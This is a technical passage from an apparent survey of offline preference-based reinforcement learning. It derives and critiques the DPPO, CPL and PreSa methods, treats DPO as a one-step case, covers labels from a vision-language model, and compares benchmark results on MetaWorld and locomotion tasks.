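The distance between a policy and a segment is the average gap between the policy's action and the recorded action:

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{t=0}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert_2\big].$$

If the policy applies torques of (0.5, 0, 0) to the hopper's three joints and the recorded torques are (0.3, 0, 0), the distance at that step is 0.2.

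Write $d^+$ for the distance to the preferred segment and $d^-$ for the distance to the rejected one. The basic score for the pair is

$$s=\log\frac{e^{-d^+}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}}=-\log\!\big(1+e^{\,d^+-d^-}\big).$$

This is the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, with the negative distance in place of the summed reward. The score is always negative, and training changes the policy to bring the score closer to zero.

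With distances of 0.2 and 0.6, the score is −0.51. If both distances grow by 1, the score is still −0.51, because it depends only on the difference between them. A policy could therefore move far from everything in the data without penalty.

To prevent this, An and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's distance by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$s_\lambda=-\log\!\big(1+e^{\,d^+-\lambda d^-}\big)\approx-\max\{0,\;d^+-\lambda d^-\}.$$

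With $\lambda=0.5$, the same drift lowers the score from −0.64 to −0.91. The paper omits the minus sign from its approximation for $\lambda=1$; as printed, the formula would reward the policy for being closer to the rejected segment. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a later direct method, reuses the weight $\lambda$.

Differentiating the score shows that the pull towards the preferred segment is $1/\lambda$ times as strong as the push away from the rejected one. An and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ for locomotion, which makes the pull twice as strong, and $\lambda=0.1$ for a robot hand and a kitchen robot, which makes it ten times as strong. At $\lambda=0$, the method would only imitate preferred segments.

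As a result, DPPO also copies some behaviour that usually loses. If all pairs had equal influence, the policy would move towards any segment that won more than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of its comparisons. This threshold is a third at $\lambda=0.5$ and about 9% at $\lambda=0.1$.

The score is based on the assumption that a good policy is closer to better recordings. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Designing an Offline Reinforcement Learning Objective from Scratch*, using true returns instead of preference labels. Their method, DOS, uses almost the same score but ranks whole trajectories by return. They used this score to order sets of policies of known quality. The rank correlation with the policies' actual performance averaged 0.62 over nine datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.88 on one half-cheetah dataset but only 0.10 on hopper medium. Distance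 is a useful stand-in for quality on most of these datasets, but not all.

### The preference predictor

The score requires a preference for every pair, but the annotator has labelled only 100 to 500 pairs per dataset. An and colleagues therefore train a *preference predictor* $\hat P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]$, a classifier that estimates which of two whole segments the annotator would prefer. It is a modified Preference Transformer. The original has to output a reward for each step, while the predictor outputs a vector for each step and computes a preference score from the combined vectors.

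Its loss has two parts:

$$L(\hat P)=L_{\text{pref}}+\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma,\sigma')}\Big[\big(\hat P[\sigma\succ\sigma']-0.5\big)^2\Big].$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled pairs. The second is a smoothness penalty on pairs of overlapping segments from the same unlabelled trajectory. Each segment is about 100 steps long, and the start of $\sigma'$ differs from that of $\sigma$ by a random number of steps with a standard deviation of 20. Without the penalty, the predictor could strongly prefer one of two segments that a person could hardly tell apart. With $\nu=1$, predicting 90% for such a pair adds 0.16 to the loss, and predicting 60% adds 0.01.

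The penalty might also hide real differences. If the hopper falls in the last 15 steps of one segment and the other ends just before the fall, a person would notice, but the penalty still pushes the prediction towards 50%.

DPPO freezes the predictor after 10,000 updates. It then draws pairs of unlabelled segments, labels the one the predictor favours as preferred, and trains the policy on the score for a million updates. An and colleagues' released code runs the two stages with separate commands.

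DPPO is therefore a direct method, but it has more than one phase. Yang and colleagues correctly list it among the methods without a reward model, but mistakes in its first network, the predictor, still reach the policy. If the predictor wrongly favours hoppers that lean forward, the policy learns to lean forward.

### What changes when the first stage predicts preferences

Unlike a reward model, the predictor doesn't have to divide credit among steps, and its architecture lets it evaluate a segment by something other than a sum of step rewards. The policy update doesn't divide credit either, so it moves the policy towards every action in a preferred segment, including any mistakes. The policy can learn to favour useful actions only if they appear more often in preferred segments than in non-preferred ones.

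DPPO also has no critic, so it doesn't add up errors over future steps or amplify them through IQL's exponential weights. But its policy can still drift into unfamiliar states at test time, as in behaviour cloning.

The policy is trained only on which segment of each pair the predictor prefers, not on how confident the predictor is. A badly overconfident predictor therefore does no extra harm as long as it picks the right segment. In a two-stage method, exaggerated rewards can distort the policy even when they rank every labelled pair correctly. The drawback of using binary labels is that a 51% prediction counts as much as a 99% one.

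An and colleagues tested the second stage alone in a small experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. They trained it with either DPPO's score or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same preference network for both. Human raters preferred the tuned model's answer to the original model's in 69.7% of 300 comparisons for DPPO and 66.7% for PPO. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points, so the experiment doesn't show that either method is better. The training also wasn't offline, because the model generated new text during it.

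### Results with human labels

The main experiments cover six locomotion datasets, two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, and two of a robot arm doing kitchen tasks in a set order. The labels for the hopper, the walker and the pen came from Kim and colleagues, and An and colleagues collected the rest. The table gives average scores. The cloning and DOS results come from the DOS experiments, which used four seeds, while the other columns use five.

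| Tasks | Behaviour cloning, no labels | IQL, true reward | DOS, true returns | Preference Transformer and IQL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 47.4 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| Pen | 55.3 | 52.6 | 78.3 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen | 40.7 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

DPPO scores 1 to 3 points below DOS, which uses true returns. Preference Transformer with IQL scores 5 to 15 points below IQL with true rewards. So replacing true rewards with human labels seems to lower scores less when the policy learns from distances. But DOS also differs from DPPO in other ways, because it compares whole trajectories and gives more weight to rare returns.

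DPPO's locomotion scores also varied much less across seeds. Their standard deviation averaged 2.7, compared with 17.1 for Preference Transformer with IQL and 6.9 for IQL with the true reward. Avoiding a critic probably helps, since IQL varied more than DPPO even with the true reward.

About four-fifths of DPPO's locomotion lead comes from the two hopper datasets. On hopper medium-expert, DPPO scored 107.2 and the baseline scored 67.8, with a standard deviation of 32. Hejna and Sadigh's tuned two-stage baseline had reached 103.0 there. On the three hopper and walker datasets where both methods used the same number of labels, DPPO averaged 96.3 and the tuned baseline 94.1, so most of DPPO's advantage disappears against a better-tuned reward model.

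DPPO scored slightly lower than Preference Transformer with IQL on half-cheetah medium-replay (40.8 against 42.3) and walker medium-expert (108.6 against 109.8). On walker medium-replay, DPPO scored 50.9, beating Preference Transformer with IQL but not Preference Transformer with CQL, which scored 52.8.

The pen results are the most striking and the hardest to explain. An and colleagues suggest that critics struggle with the hand's 24-dimensional actions. Behaviour cloning's results support this, since it beats IQL without rewards or labels. But with $\lambda=0.1$, DPPO is close to imitation, so its high score may have little to do with the preferences. DPPO also trained for ten times as many updates as the cloning baseline and used dropout, which reduces overfitting. A run with random labels would show how much the preferences contributed.

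On the kitchen tasks, the smoothness penalty may matter more than the absence of a reward model. When An and colleagues added the penalty to Preference Transformer, its average with IQL rose from 44.1 to 49.4, closing about three-quarters of the gap to DPPO. On the pen task, it rose only from 48.0 to 51.8. With CQL, the penalty made little difference on average. The table lists the same mean and standard deviation for both kitchen datasets with the penalty, possibly because of a copying error, so the kitchen result needs some caution.

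Cloning only the best recordings, as ranked by Preference Transformer's rewards, also beat DPPO on one kitchen dataset, scoring 53.4 against 49.4, but it did much worse than DPPO on the pen task.

An and colleagues tested both regularisers on hopper medium-replay. Removing either the weight $\lambda$ (by setting it to 1) or the smoothness penalty lowered the score considerably, but their exact strength mattered less. On the two hopper datasets, DPPO scored higher than Preference Transformer with IQL for every number of labels they tried, from 100 to 500 on medium-replay and from 10 to 100 on medium-expert.

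With scripted labels, DPPO again had the highest average scores. DPPO and Preference Transformer with IQL performed about as well as they had with human labels, while Preference Transformer with CQL did much worse.

### When both segments are poor

An annotator may prefer one segment even when both are bad. If one hopper falls after 20 steps and another after 40, the annotator will probably prefer the second, and DPPO will pull the policy towards the actions of a hopper that falls. Pushing the policy away from the first hopper's actions doesn't help much, because it doesn't identify a better action.

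DOS gives more weight to trajectories with rare returns, which partly compensates for datasets dominated by poor behaviour. This weighting improved its score on hopper medium-replay, where high returns are rare. DPPO can't compute these weights because it doesn't have access to the returns.

DPPO performed poorly on mixed-quality data in the MetaWorld tests in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. On recordings from online agents' training runs, with 500 scripted labels, DPPO succeeded in 15% of attempts on average over eight tasks, while a plain reward model with IQL succeeded in 40%. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 16% and 44%. IQL with the true reward reached 86%, so the recordings contained enough information for a good policy. Doubling the labels hardly helped DPPO, which suggests that a lack of labels was not its main problem. Perhaps it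 imitated poor segments or used settings tuned for other tasks.

DPPO had mixed results on recordings of a noisy expert. With 500 labels, it closed a box in 41% of attempts, more than any other preference method in the comparison. The reward model with IQL closed it in 15%. Both did poorly at hammering, with 8% for DPPO and 6% for the reward model. On a sweeping task, DPPO succeeded in 12% of attempts and the reward model in 43%, so good recordings alone don't guarantee that DPPO will do well.

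An and colleagues did not test stitching in AntMaze, because they found a bug in the benchmark. The recordings come from runs with randomly chosen goals, but the simulator uses one fixed goal. When they randomised the goal in the simulator too, IQL's average over four datasets fell from about 61 to 7, even with the true reward. That is a sound reason to leave AntMaze out. But DPPO has no mechanism for passing value from one recording to another, and these experiments don't show how much that hurts its performance.

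### Settings, noise and confidence

DPPO's regularisers also have to be tuned. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts two settings for DPPO, $\lambda$ and the strength of the smoothness penalty, and one for its own method, APPO. IQL-based methods have at least two, so by this count DPPO is no harder to tune than they are. But the best $\lambda$ may depend on the task, and it is hard to check without a simulator.

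An and colleagues acknowledge that DPPO doesn't model label noise and ignores the predictor's confidence. They left confidence out because the results were already good. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found evidence from language models that confidence can be useful. Zhang's method trains an explicit preference model, then trains the policy on its predicted probabilities. It outperformed other offline methods and came close to an iterative version of DPO, with about 42% less training time.

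DPPO could use probabilities similarly, weighting the two possible orderings of each pair by $\hat P$ and $1-\hat P$. A 51% prediction would then pull the policy almost equally towards both segments. This would reduce the effect of wrong predictions made with low confidence, but not of those made with high confidence. Two equally poor segments would still both attract the policy.

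## Turning preferences into a policy likelihood: CPL and PreSa

DPPO's score is based on a hunch that a good policy acts like the preferred recordings. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead derives a very similar loss from an assumption about how people choose.

### Judging a segment by its regret

The usual formula assumes that people compare *partial returns*, the sums of the rewards in two segments. Suppose a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and it doesn't reach the goal in either segment. Both sums are zero, so the formula gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. But if the robot is walking towards the goal in one segment and away from it in the other, most people would prefer the first.

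Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which is how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one, so the regret of a segment is its summed optimal advantage with the sign reversed. The regret model keeps the logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model and replaces the rewards:

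$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s^0_t,a^0_t)}.$$

Suppose the goal is worth 10 and five steps away, and $\gamma=0.9$. The value of the starting state is $10\times0.9^4\approx6.56$. A segment of two steps towards the goal is optimal, so its regret is 0, while a segment of two steps away from it has a regret of about 2.26. The model gives the first segment a probability of about 90% of being preferred.

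If each action leads to a predictable next state, the sum of advantages over $k$ steps simplifies to

$$-\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^tr(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^kV^*(s_k)-V^*(s_0).$$

The first term is the partial return. The other two together measure how much the robot's prospects changed during the segment. When both segments start in the same state, the two models differ only in how they score the state where each segment ends.

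Knox and colleagues compared the two models on human preferences in simple grid worlds and found that regret described the preferences better and led to better learned rewards. They also found that changes in state value carry information about people's choices that the partial return misses. Unlike the partial-return model, the regret model is also *identifiable*, which means that unlimited labels are enough to recover the best behaviour. However, it assumes that the annotator knows the best behaviour. Someone who doesn't realise that a deep crouch allows a longer hop may mark the crouch down.

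If people judge by regret, an ordinary reward model approximates the optimal advantage, and the second stage then uses it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies this case.

### From the advantage to the policy

CPL uses *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Its objective is

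$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In each state, the best policy maximises $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, and the maximum is a soft maximum over the actions:

$$V^*(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

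Dividing $e^{Q^*/\alpha}$ by its sum over the actions, which is $e^{V^*/\alpha}$, gives $\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}$, and therefore

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. The soft maximum is 2.313, so the advantages are −0.313 and −1.313. Exponentiating them gives the action probabilities, 0.731 and 0.269. Even the better action has a negative advantage because the value of the state includes the bonus for variety.

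Hejna and colleagues substitute this identity into the regret model. The advantage disappears from the formula and only the policy remains. With $\sigma^+$ for the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\frac{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\exp\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

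CPL needs no reward model, critic or value network. It uses the policy's log-probabilities as the scores and trains the policy with ordinary supervised learning.

Fitting an advantage network first and then extracting a policy from it is the more obvious approach, but it is impractical with continuous torques. A valid advantage function must satisfy $\sum_ae^{A(s,a)/\alpha}=1$ in every state, and with continuous actions the sum becomes an integral that is impractical to enforce. Writing the advantage as $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ satisfies the condition automatically because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. This also fixes the additive constant in the scores, which the labels don't determine in a reward model.

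Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL always learns the optimal policy for *some* reward function, however few labels it has. They take $\alpha\log\pi$ as the reward, for which $\pi$ is the optimal policy. But the same argument applies to any policy that gives every action some probability, including a random one, so the result doesn't show that the learned policy is good.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

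The main theorem is more informative. If the labels follow the regret model and their number is unlimited, CPL recovers the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

To see why, suppose the learned policy predicts the right probability for every pair of segments. Then its implied total advantage for a segment can differ from the true total only by a constant that is the same for all segments. If two segments differ only in their last action, any error in the learned advantage must be the same for both actions, so in a given state the error doesn't depend on the action. Since $e^{A/\alpha}$ must sum to 1 over the actions for both the learned and the true advantage, the error is zero.

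The published proof removes one step at a time by summing over the last action. This fails as written when $\gamma<1$, because the discounted advantages no longer satisfy the sum rule, but the argument above works for any positive $\gamma$. The experiments used $\gamma=1$.

The theorem assumes conditions that rarely hold with offline data. The comparisons must cover every action in every state, the network must be able to represent $\pi^*$, training must find the minimum of the loss, and the learner must use the annotator's discount factor. Hejna and colleagues list the last requirement as a limitation because it is hard to tell an annotator how much to care about the future.

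### DPO as the one-step case

A language model trained with DPO receives a prompt and produces a whole response. If the prompt is the state and the response is the action, each segment is one step long and both segments start in the same state. No next state follows, so the advantage is $A^*(s,a)=r(s,a)-V^*(s)$. The term $V^*(s)$ is the same for both responses and cancels:

$$P[a^+\succ a^-]=\frac{e^{r(s,a^+)}}{e^{r(s,a^+)}+e^{r(s,a^-)}}.$$

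In this setting, regret and partial return make identical predictions, so it doesn't matter which model describes people better.

DPO also keeps the trained model close to a reference model $\mu$. With that constraint, the optimal policy is $\pi^*(a\mid s)=\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}$. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\operatorname{logistic}\!\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\mu(a^+\mid s)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\mu(a^-\mid s)}\Big),$$

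because $V^*(s)$ cancels again. IPL reduces to the same loss in the same case, but with longer segments it needs a value network, whereas CPL gets the advantages directly from the policy. Summing the log-ratios over a longer segment gives a multi-step version of DPO, which Hejna and colleagues test as a variant of CPL and which PreSa later uses.

### Why many policies fit the same labels

Suppose $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and the log-probabilities sum to −1 for the preferred segment and −2 for the rejected one. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-1})\approx0.313$. If both sums fall by 5, to −6 and −7, the loss does not change, so the policy can drift away from the recordings without penalty, as with DPPO's unweighted score.

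Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the lost probability can go to unrecorded actions. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. The labels compare only the first two actions, and each wins half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the third action even though nobody has recorded or judged it. If the first action wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between its log-probability and the second action's widens, much as IPL's implicit rewards keep growing when nothing penalises them.

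The same problem appears in larger tasks. Each label constrains one weighted sum of log-probabilities, and a robot has far more states and actions than any dataset has labels. The loss stays the same under any policy change that doesn't alter these sums.

CPL addresses this by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by DPPO's weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is 0.693 for the sums of −1 and −2 and rises to 2.579 after both fall by 5. The weight also breaks the tie in the three-action example, where the loss is 0.88 for the policy that stays with recorded actions and 1.43 for the one that doesn't.

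In the MetaWorld experiments, CPL comes even closer to DPPO. The policy outputs one action with a fixed spread around it, and Hejna and colleagues compute its log-probability as the negative squared distance to the recorded action. With $D$ for the sum of these squared distances over a segment and no discounting, the loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\alpha(D^+-\lambda D^-)}\big).$$

DPPO's loss has the same form but averages unsquared distances, which changes which action the policy learns. Suppose two one-step segments start in the same state, the preferred torque is 0.3, the rejected torque is 0.1 and $\lambda=0.5$. DPPO's loss is lowest at 0.3, whereas CPL's is lowest at 0.5, beyond the preferred torque and further from the rejected one. Going beyond the preferred torque could help a policy improve on its recordings, or push it into unrecorded actions. With $\lambda=1$, CPL's loss would keep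 falling as the torque increased.

### Results on MetaWorld

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six robot-arm tasks. For each task, they recorded 2,500 runs of a half-trained policy, whose success rate ranged from 16% for pressing a button to 60% for opening a drawer. They cut the runs into 64-step segments and built two datasets. The *dense* dataset has 2,500 segments and a comparison for every possible pair, about 3.1 million in total. The *sparse* dataset has 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. The policy received either the simulator's state or a small camera image.

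The two-stage baseline learns a step-by-step reward model and then trains a policy with IQL. The cloning baseline first imitates all the segments, then only the preferred ones. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

| Input and dataset | Cloning preferred segments | Two-stage method | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
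| State, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL beat cloning the preferred segments by 11 to 17 points, so the rejected segments are useful too. It also beat cloning the best 5% or 10% of runs, ranked by true reward, which averaged about 48% from states. The online algorithm PPO, with a learned reward and 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator, averaged about 60% on both datasets.

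CPL's lead over the two-stage method depends heavily on the setting. With states and dense comparisons, CPL was ahead on all six tasks, by ten points on average. With images and sparse comparisons, it was ahead on two tasks and behind on four, and the two methods' averages were almost the same. Hejna and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's improvement on images to randomly shifting the images during training, which they think helps its value networks. This technique isn't available for states.

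The CPL paper suggests that CPL benefits more from extra comparisons because each segment is then compared with more informative alternatives. With more comparisons on the same 5,000 segments, CPL improved on every task except sliding a plate, while the two-stage baseline sometimes got worse. But the experiments kept the settings that had been tuned for 10,000 comparisons. On the door task, the reward model's final loss rose from almost zero to about 0.16 with eight times as many comparisons, which the paper interprets as underfitting. Training the reward model for longer might have narrowed the gap. Still, having to find suitable settings is a practical drawback of the two-stage method.

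These scores are the peaks of learning curves, averaged over eight neighbouring checkpoints and then over seeds. Hejna and colleagues chose this measure partly because supervised methods such as CPL can overfit soon after their performance peaks. As with IPL, an offline user cannot find that peak.

The saving in computation is easier to interpret. When learning from images, CPL took 10.2 hours to complete 200,000 updates on one graphics card, while the two-stage method took 16.5 hours. CPL trained 2.1 million parameters, and the two-stage method trained 9.6 million across a reward model, a critic, a value network and a policy. However, CPL has to process whole segments at once, which takes a lot of memory when they are long.

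### Labels made from CPL's own assumption

All the MetaWorld labels came from the regret model. Hejna and colleagues trained an expert policy for each task until it always succeeded, used its critic to estimate $V^*$, and labeled the segment with less regret as preferred. CPL therefore learned from labels that matched its assumption about preferences, while the baseline's reward model assumed that preferences depend on summed rewards.

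They reply that regret labels should help the baseline too. If the labels follow regret, the fitted reward model approximates $A^*$. A policy that is optimal for the true reward is also optimal when $A^*$ serves as the reward, so the baseline's objective is still correct. The problem also becomes easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

The reply is correct if the reward model has no errors. If it has errors, the baseline's critic, trained at $\gamma=0.99$, adds them up over many future steps, even though one step of lookahead would be enough for an accurate $A^*$. A baseline using the same learned reward with a much lower discount factor would have been a fairer comparison.

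A bigger concern is that CPL relies on the labels for information about what would happen after a segment ends. Regret labels contain this information because they include $V^*(s_k)$, the value of the segment's final state. CPL has no critic to carry value back from later recordings. The two-stage method does, so it can estimate that value from labels that count only the rewards inside the segment. Such labels would be a harder test for CPL, but the MetaWorld experiments don't include them.

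The regret labels weren't perfect either. Hejna and colleagues estimated the advantage in several ways that are equivalent in theory, but the resulting labels differed. They used the method whose labels best matched those from the others.

### Results with human labels

Testing on human labels avoids building in either assumption. Hejna and colleagues used the hopper and walker labels that Kim and colleagues collected.

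| Dataset | Step-by-step reward model and IQL | Preference Transformer and IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |
| Walker medium-expert | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker medium-replay | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Average | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 |

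CPL's results vary the least between runs, and it leads by more than 20 points on hopper medium-expert. It is 28 points behind Preference Transformer on walker medium-replay, and Preference Transformer also has the higher average. The step-by-step baseline is weaker here than in Hejna and Sadigh's earlier experiments, where it averaged 87.8 on the same four datasets. For this comparison, Hejna and colleagues stopped cutting segments into shorter pieces, since the other methods didn't do so.

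They suspect that the walker medium-replay labels don't follow the regret model, because one person produced them using a rule planned in advance. This explanation is less convincing given that DPPO, which doesn't assume regret, scored almost as low on the same dataset, at 50.9, and scored within two points of CPL on the two medium-expert datasets. A cause shared by both methods seems more likely, such as imitating whole segments in a dataset full of early falls.

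They also share most of their code. With only 100 to 500 labels, Hejna and colleagues first trained DPPO's preference predictor and then applied CPL's loss to its predictions, so the human-label runs had two phases. The MetaWorld version is single-phase because its only earlier step, behaviour cloning, doesn't use the preferences. So we can't tell from the human-label results how well single-phase CPL works with a few hundred labels.

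### PreSa: preferences with a safety limit

Some tasks have a limit as well as a goal, such as a robot that must deliver quickly without hitting people. In the usual formulation, each step has a *cost* as well as a reward, and the policy must maximise its return while keeping the total cost below a threshold. A two-stage method must fit both a reward model and a cost model before it trains the policy, and errors in either can lead to a collision.

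PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment) avoids both models. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) ask the annotator which of two segments does the task better, and separately whether each segment is safe. The safety label $y$ is $+1$ for safe and $-1$ for unsafe. An unsafe segment can still win the comparison, for instance if the robot takes a dangerous shortcut.

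The preferences go into the multi-step version of DPO. A behaviour-cloned policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ serves as the reference. For safety, PreSa gives each segment a similar score,

$$\psi(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which is high if the policy has become more likely to act as in the segment. The safety loss compares this score with the average score $z$ over the recorded segments:

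$$L_{\text{safety}}=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[w_y\big(1-p(\sigma,y)\big)\Big],\qquad p(\sigma,y)=\operatorname{logistic}\big(y\,(\psi(\sigma)-z)\big).$$

The weights $w_y$ balance safe and unsafe segments when one kind is more common. Before weighting, a safe segment whose score is 2 above average adds 0.12 to the loss, and an unsafe one with the same score adds 0.88. Training therefore makes safe segments more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The loss adapts a method for fine-tuning language models on answers that people marked simply as good or bad.

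The quantity $p$ can be read as the probability that the policy classifies the segment correctly. PreSa requires the average of $p$ to reach a level $\delta$ and minimises the preference loss subject to that condition. A *Lagrange multiplier* $\nu$ turns this into one objective:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\nu\ge0}\;L_{\text{pref}}+\nu\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[p(\sigma,y)]\big).$$

If $\delta$ is 0.95 and the average is 0.80, $\nu$ grows and safety counts for more in the next update. Once the average exceeds 0.95, $\nu$ shrinks and preferences count for more. The implementation also includes the weights $w_y$. After the initial cloning, PreSa is direct and single-phase because both kinds of label train the policy in one loop.

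Gong and colleagues define a safe policy as one that classifies *every* segment correctly with probability at least $\delta$, but the algorithm enforces this only on average, so a policy could fail badly on a rare and dangerous kind of segment and still pass. They also prove that the average safety score on $N$ labelled segments approaches its expected value at a rate of about $1/\sqrt N$, and conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will stay safe when deployed. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof covers only new segments from the same source as the recordings, not the states the deployed policy will reach.

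### PreSa against two-stage safety methods

Gong and colleagues used a script to generate 10,000 preference labels per task from summed rewards, with safety labels from the benchmark's true costs. The main baseline is Safe-RLHF, which fits a reward model and a cost model and, in this version, then trains CDT, a Decision Transformer with a cost limit. The table shows normalised reward, then normalised cost, with a cost below 1 counted as safe. The last row counts the safe results among the 17 tasks the paper lists as representative.

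| Tasks | Cloning safe runs, true costs | CDT, true rewards and costs | Safe-RLHF with CDT | PreSa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.27 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 1.24 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.22 / 0.89 |
| BulletGym | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| MetaDrive | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.27 / 0.44 |
| Safe tasks | 13 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 14 of 17 |

The paper prints 0.78 for PreSa's average cost in SafetyGym, but its ten task results average 0.89.

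PreSa is much safer than the two-stage method, Safe-RLHF, but earns less reward. On the four tasks where both were safe, Safe-RLHF's reward averaged 0.35 and PreSa's 0.32. CDT was safe on only seven tasks even with true rewards and costs, so much of Safe-RLHF's difficulty staying safe comes from CDT. The learned models also made it less safe. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, CDT was safe on all three tasks with true costs but on none with learned costs.

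Cloning complete runs that met the true cost limit was about as safe as PreSa and earned more reward in SafetyGym and BulletGym, but it requires the cost of whole runs. Cloning only the segments labelled safe uses information that is also available to PreSa, and it was safe on seven tasks.

The setting $\delta$ works as intended. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 on a drone task cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. The temperature $\alpha$ is less predictable. On a ball-running task, the cost was about 0.1 for $\alpha$ of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, but 2.8 for 0.6. Gong and colleagues call the method robust to $\alpha$, but a user who chose 0.6 would have deployed an unsafe policy and might not have been able to tell from the offline data.

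The PreSa paper justifies preferences based on summed rewards by noting that the reward and its optimal advantage lead to the same policy, which is true when each is used as the reward for reinforcement learning. The two can still produce different preference labels, because summed rewards ignore where a segment ends. PreSa has no critic to supply this missing information, which may be one reason for its modest rewards.

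In a final test, people labelled recordings of simulated driving and then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each run. They rated 87% of PreSa's runs safe at an intersection and 83% on a U-turn, compared with 70% and 55% for Safe-RLHF. When CPL was trained on a single "overall" preference that mixed safety with progress, 80% of its runs were rated safe at the intersection and 73% on the U-turn. With ten runs per method for each of three seeds, PreSa's lead over CPL could be due to chance, so the benefit of asking about safety separately remains uncertain.

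### Labels from a vision-language model

Two other extensions change where the comparisons come from. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the annotator with Gemini, a model that takes both images and text. For each pair of segments, they gave Gemini three frames from each segment and a sentence describing the task. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about ten hours, and 19 to 31% of the labels were wrong, depending on the task.

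CPL trained on Gemini's labels succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, averaged over four MetaWorld tasks. A reward model with IQL reached 61.7% on the same preference dataset, and CPL with correct labels reached 78.3%. The effect of wrong labels varied widely by task. With Gemini's labels, the success rate on a sweeping task was 65.5% instead of 84.0%, but on plate-sliding it was slightly higher than with correct labels.

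Luu and colleagues improved their results by discarding ties and by choosing each task's dropout rate based on its success rate, which requires test runs. With one fixed dropout rate for all tasks, the average success rate is still 68.7%, so tuning it per task explains little of the lead. They didn't retune the reward model for offline data, which may explain more of it.

### Recorded and invented failures

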